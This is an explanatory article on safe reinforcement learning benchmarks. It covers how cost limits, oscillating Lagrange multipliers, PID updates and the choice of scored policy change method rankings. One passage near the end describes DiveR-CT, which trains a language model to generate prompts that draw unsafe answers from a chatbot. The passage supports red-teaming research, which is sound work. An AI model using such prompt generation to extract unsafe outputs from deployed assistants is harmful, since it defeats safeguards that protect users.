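# How cost limits, unstable multipliers and random seeds change the rankings of safe reinforcement learning methods

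## What does a result in constrained reinforcement learning report?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and learns to favor actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to limit the harm the agent does, both after training and, ideally, during it. Most work in the field uses constrained reinforcement learning, which scores harm separately from reward and sets a limit on that score. Researchers compare methods on shared simulated tasks, usually by two numbers per method, the reward it earned and the harm it did.

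### One robot, two scores

A typical task is PointGoal1, from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. A small robot, Point, drives around a flat arena with one motor for turning and one for going forward or back. One circle on the floor is the goal, and several others are hazards. Point earns reward for moving toward the goal and more for entering it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot can drive straight across hazards, but every time step it spends inside one adds 1 to a separate tally, the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Then the simulator shuffles the layout so the robot can't just memorise a route.

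The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Here it is a neural network that turns sensor readings into probabilities over motor commands. Layouts differ and the policy itself is partly random, so a single episode tells you little. The quantities of interest are averages: J_R(π), the expected total reward per episode under policy π, and J_C(π), the expected total cost. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal statement of the problem, combines them:

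maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit. At d = 25, Point may spend an average of up to 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. Policies with costs of 5 and 24 are both within this limit, so they are ranked by reward alone.

Many papers define J_R and J_C with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards and costs, but report undiscounted sums in their tables. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) do this in *CRAX*, a recent benchmark, and treat the undiscounted sums as estimates of the discounted quantities. The two are on very different scales. A robot that incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step reaches 25 over a 1,000-step episode, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is only about 2.5. A limit of 25 in a results table therefore applies to the undiscounted sum.

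### A price on cost

Most of the methods in these tables handle the limit by putting a price on cost. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost. As long as λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, and the agent simply maximises reward minus λ times cost.

Everything then depends on the price. Suppose Point has only three options: cut across the hazards, drive around them, or stay parked. With invented numbers, the scores J_R − λJ_C come out like this:

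| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 25 | 60 | **19** | −5 | −35 |
| Drive around | 15 | 20 | 13 | **5** | −5 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Below λ = 0.25 the agent cuts across, and above 0.75 it doesn't move at all. It does what the designer wanted only between those values. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the same point in general terms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym: too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the safety they want.

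OpenAI illustrates the way out with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning you set the fine once, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning you choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure adjust the fine until the car meets it. A Lagrangian method does this after each batch of experience with an update such as

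λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same logic: λ grows while the policy exceeds the cost budget, and the agent feels a stronger penalty. The formal version is a contest in which the policy maximises L and λ minimises it. If cost sits above d, then λ can rise without bound and make that policy worthless. If cost sits below d, λ falls toward zero and the agent can go back to chasing reward. In practice λ reacts late and cost tends to swing around the limit.

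### The methods in the tables

The same names come up again and again. The descriptions below mostly follow Tomilin and colleagues, who ran all of these methods except CPO.

| Method | What it does about cost |
|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | Improves the policy in small steps on reward alone and ignores cost, which makes it a reference point for the reward available without safety. |
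| PPO-Lagrangian | Runs PPO on reward minus λ times cost and adjusts λ during training. |
| PID Lagrangian | Sets λ from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the recent rise in cost, where the plain method uses only the accumulated violation. |
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation) | Solves, at every update, for the best nearby policy that a local estimate puts within the limit. |
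| FOCOPS | Also looks for the best nearby policy under a cost bound, then fits the neural network to that solution. |
| P3O | Raises a penalty on cost when the policy breaks the limit, without a separate multiplier update. |
| CRPO | Takes a step that improves reward when estimated cost is within the limit and a step that reduces cost when it isn't. |
| Sauté | Adds a safety budget to what the agent observes, so that the constraint becomes part of the environment. |

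TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), another method that considers only reward, also turns up often, both plain and in a Lagrangian version.

### Safety Gym sets the rules

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without making unacceptable errors. Before 2019, papers on it used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods worked well. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for the problem. They argued that safety engineering works by keeping a system away from hazards, and that this is a constraint rather than something to trade off against productivity. They also expected a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between jobs better than a reward function would.

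They also argued that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, meaning that once a system meets the requirement, lowering the cost further does not make it meaningfully safer. If so, a pass mark is justified, because a table that marks methods only as safe or unsafe leaves out nothing important. But if each further step inside a hazard does about as much damage as the one before, costs of 24 and 26 are nearly the same result, and a pass mark between them still labels one safe and the other unsafe.

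One objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn cost functions from human data, as it can learn rewards. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't help with the benchmark itself, where the cost is whatever the simulator counts. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) says plainly that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but its crude hazards can't show whether a system is safe to deploy.

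The suite has 18 constrained environments: three robots (Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of hazards. Ray and colleagues tracked three quantities:

- the average reward per episode
- the average cost per episode
- the cost rate, meaning all the cost from the whole of training divided by the number of steps

They then ranked agents by two rules. Any agent that breaks the cost limit is worse than any agent that stays within it. Between two agents that both stay within it, one dominates if it does better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

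The cost limit d was 25 in every environment. Ray and colleagues give no reason for the number. They call d a hyperparameter (an experimental setting), and they deliberately left the threshold in the Safety Gym software for the human designer to choose.

These are their results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments. Every measure is scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the agent's cost above the limit divided by PPO's cost above the limit, and it counts as zero when the agent's cost is below the limit.

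| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the cost limit and CPO did not, so CPO ranked below them under the first rule. OpenAI called this surprising because it contradicted an earlier result. CPO's theory also gave reason to expect better. A theorem bounds how much a new policy's cost can exceed the old one's if the two policies behave similarly, and CPO uses that bound to guarantee that every update nearly satisfies the limit. Achiam, who helped create both CPO and Safety Gym, attributed the failure to approximation error. CPO limits an approximation of the expected cost, and it did so correctly in the experiments, but the approximation had become inaccurate.

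In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) summarised the comparison by writing that simple Lagrangian algorithms had performed as well as CPO or better. That is true if every method that violates the limit is ranked last, but CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method. No other method beats CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian on both reward and violation, whereas TRPO-Lagrangian beats PPO-Lagrangian on both. The data support the claim that Lagrangian methods obey the limit better, but whether they are better overall depends on how much obeying the limit is worth.

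The Doggo results show that a method can have low constraint violation and still earn no reward. PPO-Lagrangian's average violation there was 0.021, which is almost perfect, but its average reward was 0.0. In effect, it had learned to avoid violations by not doing the task. CPO wasn't a solution either, because it earned 0.552 of PPO's reward with slightly more violation than PPO, which had no constraint.

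Each result comes from three seeds, or repeat runs that differ only in their random numbers. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned against taking the results as each method's best. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used. Still, *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with other robots, found the same order on safety, with Lagrangian methods the safest and CPO-type methods next. The Lagrangian methods' greater safety again came with lower reward.

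### Safety-Gymnasium inherits them

Safety Gym depended on a software package that lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots, the three original tasks and the cost limit of 25. They added more robots, new tasks (some with speed limits) and a library of 16 algorithms.

Their results tables use color to apply the first of the Safety Gym rules. Results over the cost limit appear in grey, results within it in black, and the highest reward within the limit in green. On PointGoal1, CPO earned a reward of 20.52, but its result is grey because its cost of 27.44 was over the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 18.99 at a cost of 22.87, which is within the limit.

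The inherited limit requires a larger reduction in cost on some tasks than on others. Ji and colleagues measured a cost for unconstrained PPO of about 48 on PointGoal1 and about 159 on PointGoal2, the version with more hazards. To meet a limit of 25, a method therefore has to cut that cost by roughly half on the first task and by about five sixths on the second.

Safety Gym's cost rate measure covers the whole of training, but the Safety-Gymnasium results tables leave it out and give reward and cost from evaluation runs. Tomilin and colleagues still used a cost limit of 25 in 2026, and their summary counts a "win" for the method with the highest reward among those under the limit.

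### The same results, reported twice

Suppose five methods have trained on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, and these are the (invented) results for their final policies. First, as a fixed-limit table:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Verdict at d = 25 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 48 | Unsafe | – |
| B | 20 | 27 | Unsafe | – |
| C | 19 | 23 | Safe | 1 |
| D | 11 | 18 | Safe | 3 |
| E | 12 | 10 | Safe | 2 |

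Method C wins, and methods A and B fail. B exceeded the cost limit by 2 and A by 23, but a reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell how much the two failures differ.

A Pareto front drops the verdict. It keeps every result that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other:

| Method | Cost | Reward | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 18 | 11 | No: E has more reward at less cost |
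| C | 23 | 19 | Yes |
| B | 27 | 20 | Yes |
| A | 48 | 25 | Yes |

Now no method wins, and only D loses, although it had passed the safety test. B and C are neighbouring compromises, with B earning one more unit of reward than C for four more units of cost. Readers must decide for themselves whether the extra reward is worth the extra cost. The front also includes A, which may be far too dangerous for anyone to use.

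The table doesn't show that B would win at a limit of d = 30, because these methods were trained toward a limit of 25. Given a limit of 30, C would probably have taken more risks and earned more reward too. A fuller comparison trains each method at several limits and draws a curve for each method, which takes several times as much computation.

### What "safe" can mean

When a results table marks a method as safe, it nearly always means that the final policy's average cost is within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, run the final policy for 128 episodes and call it safe if the mean cost is below 25. This test is weaker than their formal definition, which requires the expected cost to stay within the limit from every possible starting state, because low costs on easy layouts can offset costs above the limit on hard ones.

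A policy whose mean cost is within the limit can still exceed it in some episodes. If 90 of 100 test episodes have a cost of 10 and the other 10 have a cost of 150, the mean is 24 and the policy passes, although one episode in ten reached six times the limit. The average may be all that matters when the cost represents wear on a robot's joints, but when it represents collisions with people, the high-cost episodes matter most. Other kinds of constraint address these episodes directly. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, which cap the probability of a high-cost episode, and constraints on the average of the worst few outcomes. Tomilin and colleagues mention almost-sure constraints, which the agent must satisfy with probability one. A paper can also keep the average constraint and report the violation rate as well as the mean episode cost, as *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context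 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

Neither claim covers what happened during training. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, with an average cost of 50 in the first half and 20 in the second. Its final policy meets the limit with a cost of 20, but during training the agent spent 350,000 steps inside hazards, 100,000 more than the limit would have allowed. Stooke and colleagues treat safety at the end of training and safety throughout training as separate problems. The usual problem requires the final policy to satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. The other, which they consider closer to the real aim, requires every policy from the first update to the last to satisfy it. Keeping the average cost over training within the limit, which the Safety Gym cost rate can check, falls between the two, since low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

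Exceeding the cost limit during training hurts nobody in a simulator, but it matters when a real machine is learning. Achiam describes the extreme case, in which the limit marks the margin before a catastrophe that must never happen. He concludes that the ordinary Lagrangian method would be disqualified there, however well its final policy scores, because its cost oscillates during training.

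## Why does cost swing above and below the limit during training?

Stooke and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo robot to press buttons (the DoggoButton1 task) using a Lagrangian version of PPO and a cost limit of 200. Cost swung above and below the limit throughout training, and the multiplier λ followed a quarter of a cycle behind. In most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and was slow to settle. The rule that sets λ causes these swings, and a model with two variables and no randomness is enough to reproduce them.

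### λ is a running total

In control engineers' notation, the update for λ given earlier is

λ ← (λ + K_I(J_C − d))₊

where K_I is the step size η and the small plus sign stands for the floor at zero. Ignore that floor for a moment and start from λ = 0. Then λ is K_I times the sum of all violations so far, where an update with cost under the limit counts as a negative violation. Control engineers call this integral control. A heater that worked this way would turn itself up for as long as the room was too cold, so it would reach its highest setting just as the room became warm enough.

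Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01, and cost stays at 45 for 50 updates. λ climbs to 10. If cost then drops to 25, λ stays at 10 because the violation is zero. If a λ of 4 would be enough to hold cost at the limit, the earlier period above the limit has to be followed by a period below it to bring λ down from 10 to 4, for example 30 updates at a cost of 5.

In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) describe the same cycle of too little enforcement followed by too much in constrained training generally. This instability remains a broadly recognised challenge even for methods with a single multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

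Updating λ more slowly doesn't obviously help. The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### A weight on a spring

The swings also follow from the equations. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, a paper from 1988 on neural networks, derived them for continuous time, and Stooke and colleagues carried the derivation over to safe reinforcement learning. Write θ for the parameters of the policy network, f(θ) for minus the reward, and g(θ) = J_C − d for the violation. A dot means rate of change over training. The policy moves downhill on f + λg, and λ adds up the violation at a rate α:

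θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

Now differentiate the first equation with respect to time. The right-hand side changes for two reasons. The slopes ∇f and ∇g change as θ moves, and λ itself changes at the rate αg. Collecting terms gives

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring: it pulls the parameters back toward the limit, and pulls harder the larger the violation. The middle term is friction. Its strength depends on A, the damping matrix, which measures how curved the reward and cost are as functions of the parameters. (The derivation treats the limit as an equality, J_C = d, to keep the notation simple. Standard techniques extend it to J_C ≤ d.)

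A weight on a spring comes to rest only if friction takes energy out of it. Platt and Barr define the energy of the training process as half the squared speed of the parameters θ plus half the squared violation, and show that it changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇, where the matrix A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, it resists motion in every direction, so the energy falls and the system settles on the constraint, usually after some shrinking swings. If A is zero, the energy stays constant and the swings continue forever.

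Platt and Barr got undamped oscillations when they used the method to recover a coded message from a noisy signal, a problem with a linear objective. Adding a penalty on the squared constraint violation stopped the oscillations, and any penalty strength from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

A is not guaranteed to be positive definite when the policy is a neural network, and there is a reason to expect weak friction. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) notes that if you describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies. Linear functions have no curvature, so in that description A is zero. Networks don't move through visit frequencies in straight lines, so this only suggests that friction may be weak in real training.

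The equation also explains the lag. If the violation rises and falls like a cosine wave, its running total follows a sine wave, which peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, later. λ keeps growing while cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost falls back to the limit. The pressure on the policy to reduce cost is therefore strongest just as the violation ends. Stooke and colleagues treat this 90-degree shift as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

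### A toy oscillator

The following example is invented, but you can check it with a calculator. Let x be cost minus the limit. Let z be the error in λ, meaning how far λ is above the value that would hold cost steady. Assume that each unit of excess λ lowers cost by 1 per update, and that K_I = 0.01. Both variables update at once, from their old values:

x ← x − z

z ← z + 0.01x

There is no noise or friction, and both cost and λ can fall below zero. Training starts with cost 20 above the limit and λ at the right value, so x = 20 and z = 0.

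If you plot x against 10z, each update rotates the point 5.7 degrees around the origin and moves it 0.5% farther away. A full turn takes about 63 updates, during which the swing grows by 37%.

The remedy is to let λ respond to the current violation as well as to the total. Adding 0.2x to λ changes the first line to x ← x − (z + 0.2x) and leaves the second line unchanged. The behaviour of the pair then depends on the roots of r² − 1.8r + 0.81 = 0, which factors into (r − 0.9)² = 0 and so has a double root at 0.9. Complex roots would cause cycling, but this root is real, and its value of 0.9 means that the error eventually shrinks by roughly a tenth per update.

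| Update | x, running total only | z, running total only | x, with 0.2x added to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | −0.5 | 2.2 | −2.9 |
| 24 | −16.5 | 1.5 | −2.7 |
| 32 | −23.4 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| 40 | −16.2 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| 48 | 1.8 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 56 | 20.2 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| 63 | 27.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

At update 16, cost is almost exactly at the limit, but the multiplier λ is too high by nearly its largest margin. By update 32, λ is about right again, but cost is 23 below the limit. With the extra term, cost crosses the limit once, falls about 3 below it, and slowly returns to it.

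The swings grow partly because both variables are updated at once. Stooke and colleagues' training loop instead sets λ first and then trains the policy with the new value. In the toy problem, that order keeps the swings at a constant size but doesn't stop them. This agrees with a general result cited by Sohrabi and colleagues that, on linear problems of this type, simultaneous updates diverge while alternating updates stay bounded.

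### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the running total. The resulting PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative) is the workhorse of industrial control. They believed they were the first to apply even the proportional part to a learned Lagrange multiplier. The rule has three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and starts with the total I and the previous cost at zero. After each batch of experience it goes through these lines:

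| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ ← J_C − d | The current violation, negative if cost is under the limit. |
| ∂ ← (J_C − J_C,prev)₊ | The rise in cost since the last measurement. A fall counts as zero. |
| I ← (I + Δ)₊ | The running total of violations, never below zero. |
| λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊ | The new multiplier, never below zero. |
| J_C,prev ← J_C | Store the cost for next time. |

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

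The proportional term, K_P Δ, corresponds to 0.2x in the toy example. It is zero when cost equals the limit, and it pulls λ down when cost is below the limit. In the spring equation, it changes the damping matrix from A to A + β∇g∇ᵀg, where β is the strength of the term. The added matrix is never negative and acts in the direction in which cost changes, so it adds damping where it is needed. Platt and Barr's penalty on squared violations has a similar effect, but it also adds another curvature term that may counteract the damping.

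The proportional term alone can't hold cost at the limit. If a task needs λ = 0.5 to stay at the limit and K_P is 0.05, a purely proportional rule gives λ = 0.5 only while cost is 10 above the limit. The running total removes this permanent violation because it can keep λ at 0.5 when the current violation is zero.

The derivative term can raise λ before cost exceeds the limit. For example, suppose cost rises from 15 to 20, with a limit of 25, K_P = 0.05, K_D = 0.1 and a running total of zero. The proportional term contributes −0.25 and the derivative term +0.5, so λ is 0.25 even though cost is still below the limit. The ordinary method would keep λ at zero until cost passed 25, by which time the policy would already be moving toward riskier behaviour and would overshoot. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it slows a rise toward the limit without opposing a fall.

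In the equations, the derivative term acts like extra mass in the direction that cost changes, plus a force that depends on how the cost function curves. Stooke and colleagues warn that this may be prone to instability. The derivative term is also sensitive to noise, because the difference between two noisy cost measurements is noisier than either one. In their experiments, the researchers smoothed both the proportional and derivative signals, and computed the derivative from costs 15 updates apart instead of one.

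### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues combined the rule with PPO and chose the gains by hand. They plotted single runs on DoggoButton1 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With an integral gain (K_I) of 0.01 and no proportional term, cost and reward both oscillated. A proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at all four limits.

In one experiment on DoggoGoal2, a crowded version of the task of reaching a goal, the cost limit was fixed at 50 and a wide range of K_I values was tested, with four runs per setting. As K_I rose, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. This required no new terms, but reward fell at high K_I.

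The toy model suggests why both things happen. λ usually starts at zero, so it is typically too low at first. If it starts too low by 2, cost swings by roughly 2/√K_I, which is 20 at K_I = 0.01 and 10 at K_I = 0.04. A given error in cost, in turn, makes λ swing by an amount proportional to √K_I. A faster update therefore makes cost steadier but λ less steady, and noise in the cost measurements disturbs λ again at every update.

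Stooke and colleagues tested this on DoggoButton1 at a limit of 200. They divide the training objective by 1 + λ to keep updates from becoming too large, so the share of each update that goes into reducing cost is u = λ/(1 + λ). When u is near 1, the robot learns almost nothing about pressing buttons. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, u swung between its extremes over the first 500 updates. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u held fairly steady, so the robot could learn to increase its reward at every update, and most of the oscillation in cost disappeared.

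On DoggoGoal2, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most swings to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high up to a K_I of about 0.1. The pattern was the same on three other tasks, one for each robot, where the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for every K_I below 0.1. Above that, the fast running total dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

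The derivative term also removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1, both for the ordinary method and for the version with a proportional term. In another test, the limit was raised 5 million steps into training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, cost rose more gradually toward the new limit and overshot it less.

### How well the remedy travels

These are good results, from a team that tuned its own method on four tasks. Later work supports the damping but is less kind about the tuning. Sohrabi and colleagues found that a larger proportional gain damps oscillation steadily and predictably, on problems outside reinforcement learning such as training classifiers under fairness constraints. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID in reinforcement learning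 is highly sensitive to its gains, and that good gains rarely carry over from one task to another. They compared the ordinary and PID updates on two robot tasks, with four base methods. DDPG and TD3, the two that are new here, learn from stored past experience. The figures are the percentage of training in which cost was over the limit:

| Base method | CarPush, ordinary | CarPush, PID | RacecarGoal, ordinary | RacecarGoal, PID |
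|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 81 | 72 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 64 | 49 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 71 | 72 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 75 | 73 |

PID helped in seven of the eight comparisons, often by less than the variation between runs. The PID figure for PPO on RacecarGoal is 72 ± 25. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival update rule, which did better than PID in every row, so they had little incentive to find the best PID gains.

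The percentages make the swings look worse than they are, because a policy that hovered right at the limit, with a little noise, would be over it about half the time. The average size of the violation is a better measure of the swings, and PID reduced it considerably in some cases, from 21 to 12 for PPO on CarPush and from 23 to 12 for TRPO on RacecarGoal.

PID is harder to tune when a task has several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with more than one cost, using gains similar to those in the 2020 experiments, and only a narrow range, such as K_I = 0.001, tracked the limits fairly stably. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms aim to reduce oscillation and overshoot, but lists the additional settings they require as a drawback. Ji and colleagues warn in their tuning advice that setting K_P or K_D too high can itself make λ oscillate.

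They also say that a high learning rate for λ causes excessive oscillation, which seems to contradict the DoggoGoal2 result. The two may be compatible, because Stooke and colleagues saw the swings in cost disappear at high K_I while λ fluctuated wildly. Whether a fast update counts as stable therefore depends on whether you look at cost or λ.

### The limit decides how much there is to see

These swings require λ to change direction, and Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that it doesn't when the limit is extreme. Suppose the cost of any policy must lie between 0 and some maximum B. With a limit of 0, the violation J_C − d is never negative, so λ never falls. It rises until cost dominates the objective and the agent gives up on reward. With a limit of B, the violation is never positive, so λ drops to zero and stays there, and the agent pursues reward as if there were no constraint.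 The violation can keep changing sign only when the limit is between these extremes.

The paper's smallest example has two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has zero for both, and the agent may take the first at most half the time. Reward minus λ times cost is then 1 − λ for the first action and 0 for the second, so the agent should always take the first action when λ is below 1 and never take it when λ is above 1. The correct answer is to take each action half the time, but no value of λ makes that strictly better than every other choice. An agent trained on this problem with the ordinary method oscillated.

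In a larger test, a simulated two-legged walker was trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. At the extreme limits, 0.1 and 1.0, the result closely matched an agent trained on a single objective. At limits in between, a single run alternated between walking normally, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which obeys it but doesn't move the walker forward. The average over several seeds still looked stable. Similarly, the average of two toy oscillator runs half a cycle apart would stay close to the limit even though each run swung above and below it.

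The argument shows where oscillation is possible, but not how large it will be. Which limits count as extreme also depends on the task. On PointGoal1, an unconstrained agent has a cost of about 48, so λ isn't needed to keep cost under a limit of 60, even if cost could in principle go much higher. The usual limit of 25 is well inside the range where λ can be pushed both up and down.

How unstable the ordinary Lagrangian method looks depends on the chosen cost limit. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the limits in one established benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, were extreme and selected to avoid oscillation. On such a benchmark, the ordinary method looks steady and a damped version has little to improve. They then collected tasks and limits that do make standard agents oscillate, called the collection the Oscillating Control Suite, and found that their own method beat the ordinary one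 and PID there. The suite is a fair test of whether a method reduces oscillation, but it can't show how common oscillation is. Stooke and colleagues' observation that most Safety Gym environments showed oscillation or slow overshoot is better evidence of that, since they didn't design those tasks to provoke it.

### A case where the swings may help

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, used a Lagrangian method for red teaming, which means searching for prompts that get a chatbot to give unsafe answers. They trained one language model to write such prompts for another and rewarded it for variety. The constraint required the answers to be unsafe enough on average, so the first model violated it by writing prompts that drew answers that were too safe. Cost rose and fell repeatedly during training, and λ followed slightly behind.

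The researchers left the swings in cost alone. They believe each swing acts as a small reset: the model breaks out of the kind of attack it has settled on, and when it returns within the constraint, the reward for variety pushes it toward new topics. They did not measure this effect, but their interpretation is plausible because they wanted the prompts written throughout training and did not need the final policy to be good.

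## Which policy should be scored when training does not settle?

A results table gives each method one row, but a training run produces hundreds of policies, one after each update. Which policy is scored hardly matters if cost has settled near the limit, because the late policies are similar, but it can determine the ranking if cost is still swinging.

### Safe on average

Suppose a robot can learn only two policies, and the cost limit is 25. Policy A avoids the hazards and earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0. Policy C goes through them and earns 30 at a cost of 40. With a multiplier of λ, A scores 10 and C scores 30 − 40λ, so training favors C when λ is below 0.5 and A when it is above.

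Neither policy is a good answer, because A leaves the whole cost allowance unused and C exceeds the limit. The robot does best by using C in 62.5% of episodes and A in the rest, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 22.5.

Now train the robot with the ordinary update and a step size of 0.01, and let the agent switch immediately to whichever policy scores higher. Each update on C raises λ by 0.15, and each update on A lowers it by 0.25. Starting from λ = 0.62, the run repeats itself every eight updates:

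| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Policy | A | C | A | C | C | A | C | C |
| Cost | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The agent uses C in five updates out of eight, which is exactly 62.5%. Averaged over time, the run has solved the problem. What a paper would report about it is another matter:

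| What the paper scores | Reward | Cost | Verdict at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final policy, if training stops on A | 10 | 0 | Safe |
| The final policy, if training stops on C | 30 | 40 | Unsafe |
| The average over updates 1 to 8 | 22.5 | 25 | Safe |
| The average over updates 1 to 3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Safe |
| The average over updates 6 to 8 | 23.3 | 26.7 | Unsafe |

A rival method that settles on a reward of 20 and a cost of 24 wins in four of these five cases and loses to the eight-update average.

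Averaging over seeds can hide the problem. If five seeds stop at different points and three of them end on policy C, the mean cost is 24 and the mean reward is 22. The method then looks safe in the table, although three of its five final policies exceed the cost limit by 15.

You could deploy the average by drawing one of the stored policies at random before each episode. This mixture satisfies the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d as the problem defines it. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why people rarely do this. It requires storing every policy from training, and the constraint holds only on average over the random draw, so the policy you draw may violate it badly. In the example, 62.5% of episodes would have a cost of 40. Averaging the networks' parameters would avoid this storage, but Moskovitz and colleagues note that it doesn't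 work for deep networks. A network whose weights lie halfway between those of A and C needn't behave like a mixture of the two.

### Two kinds of convergence

These cases correspond to two kinds of convergence in the theory. Let π₁, π₂, … be the policies from successive updates and λ₁, λ₂, … the multipliers. A method has average-iterate convergence if the average of the first K policies and multipliers approaches a solution as K grows. Policies are averaged by their visit frequencies, not their network weights. A method has last-iterate convergence if the latest pair, π_K and λ_K, approaches a solution. The run above has average-iterate convergence but not last-iterate convergence, because its latest policy is always A or C.

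The standard guarantee for Lagrangian methods covers only the average policy and the average multiplier λ over training. The method treats the policy and λ as opponents in a game and updates each with a rule that does almost as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. A classic result in game theory shows that their averages then converge, but it doesn't show that the latest policy and λ do.

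Freezing λ at the right value and training once more may not produce the right mixture. As in the two-action problem of the previous section, no frozen λ singles it out. At λ = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them score 10. With λ frozen, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which always has an optimal policy without randomness, but the constrained problem may need a random one. Moskovitz and colleagues call the idea that a frozen λ is enough the scalarization fallacy.

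### Making the last policy converge

One remedy is to reward randomness. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds an entropy bonus, which is larger for more random policies, and a quadratic term that stabilises λ. In the A and C example, with the bonus alone at a weight of 1, the best share of C falls smoothly from 99% at λ = 0.385 to 1% at λ = 0.615. At λ ≈ 0.487 the best policy is the 62.5% mixture, so the run can now stay at that multiplier. However, the agent solves a slightly different problem and usually ends up with a little less reward.

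A second remedy, the optimistic update, replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is a crude forecast of the next gradient, and it bends the path inward. In the toy oscillator from the previous section, the swings grew by 37% per cycle. They shrink by about 27% per cycle if both x and z use optimistic updates.

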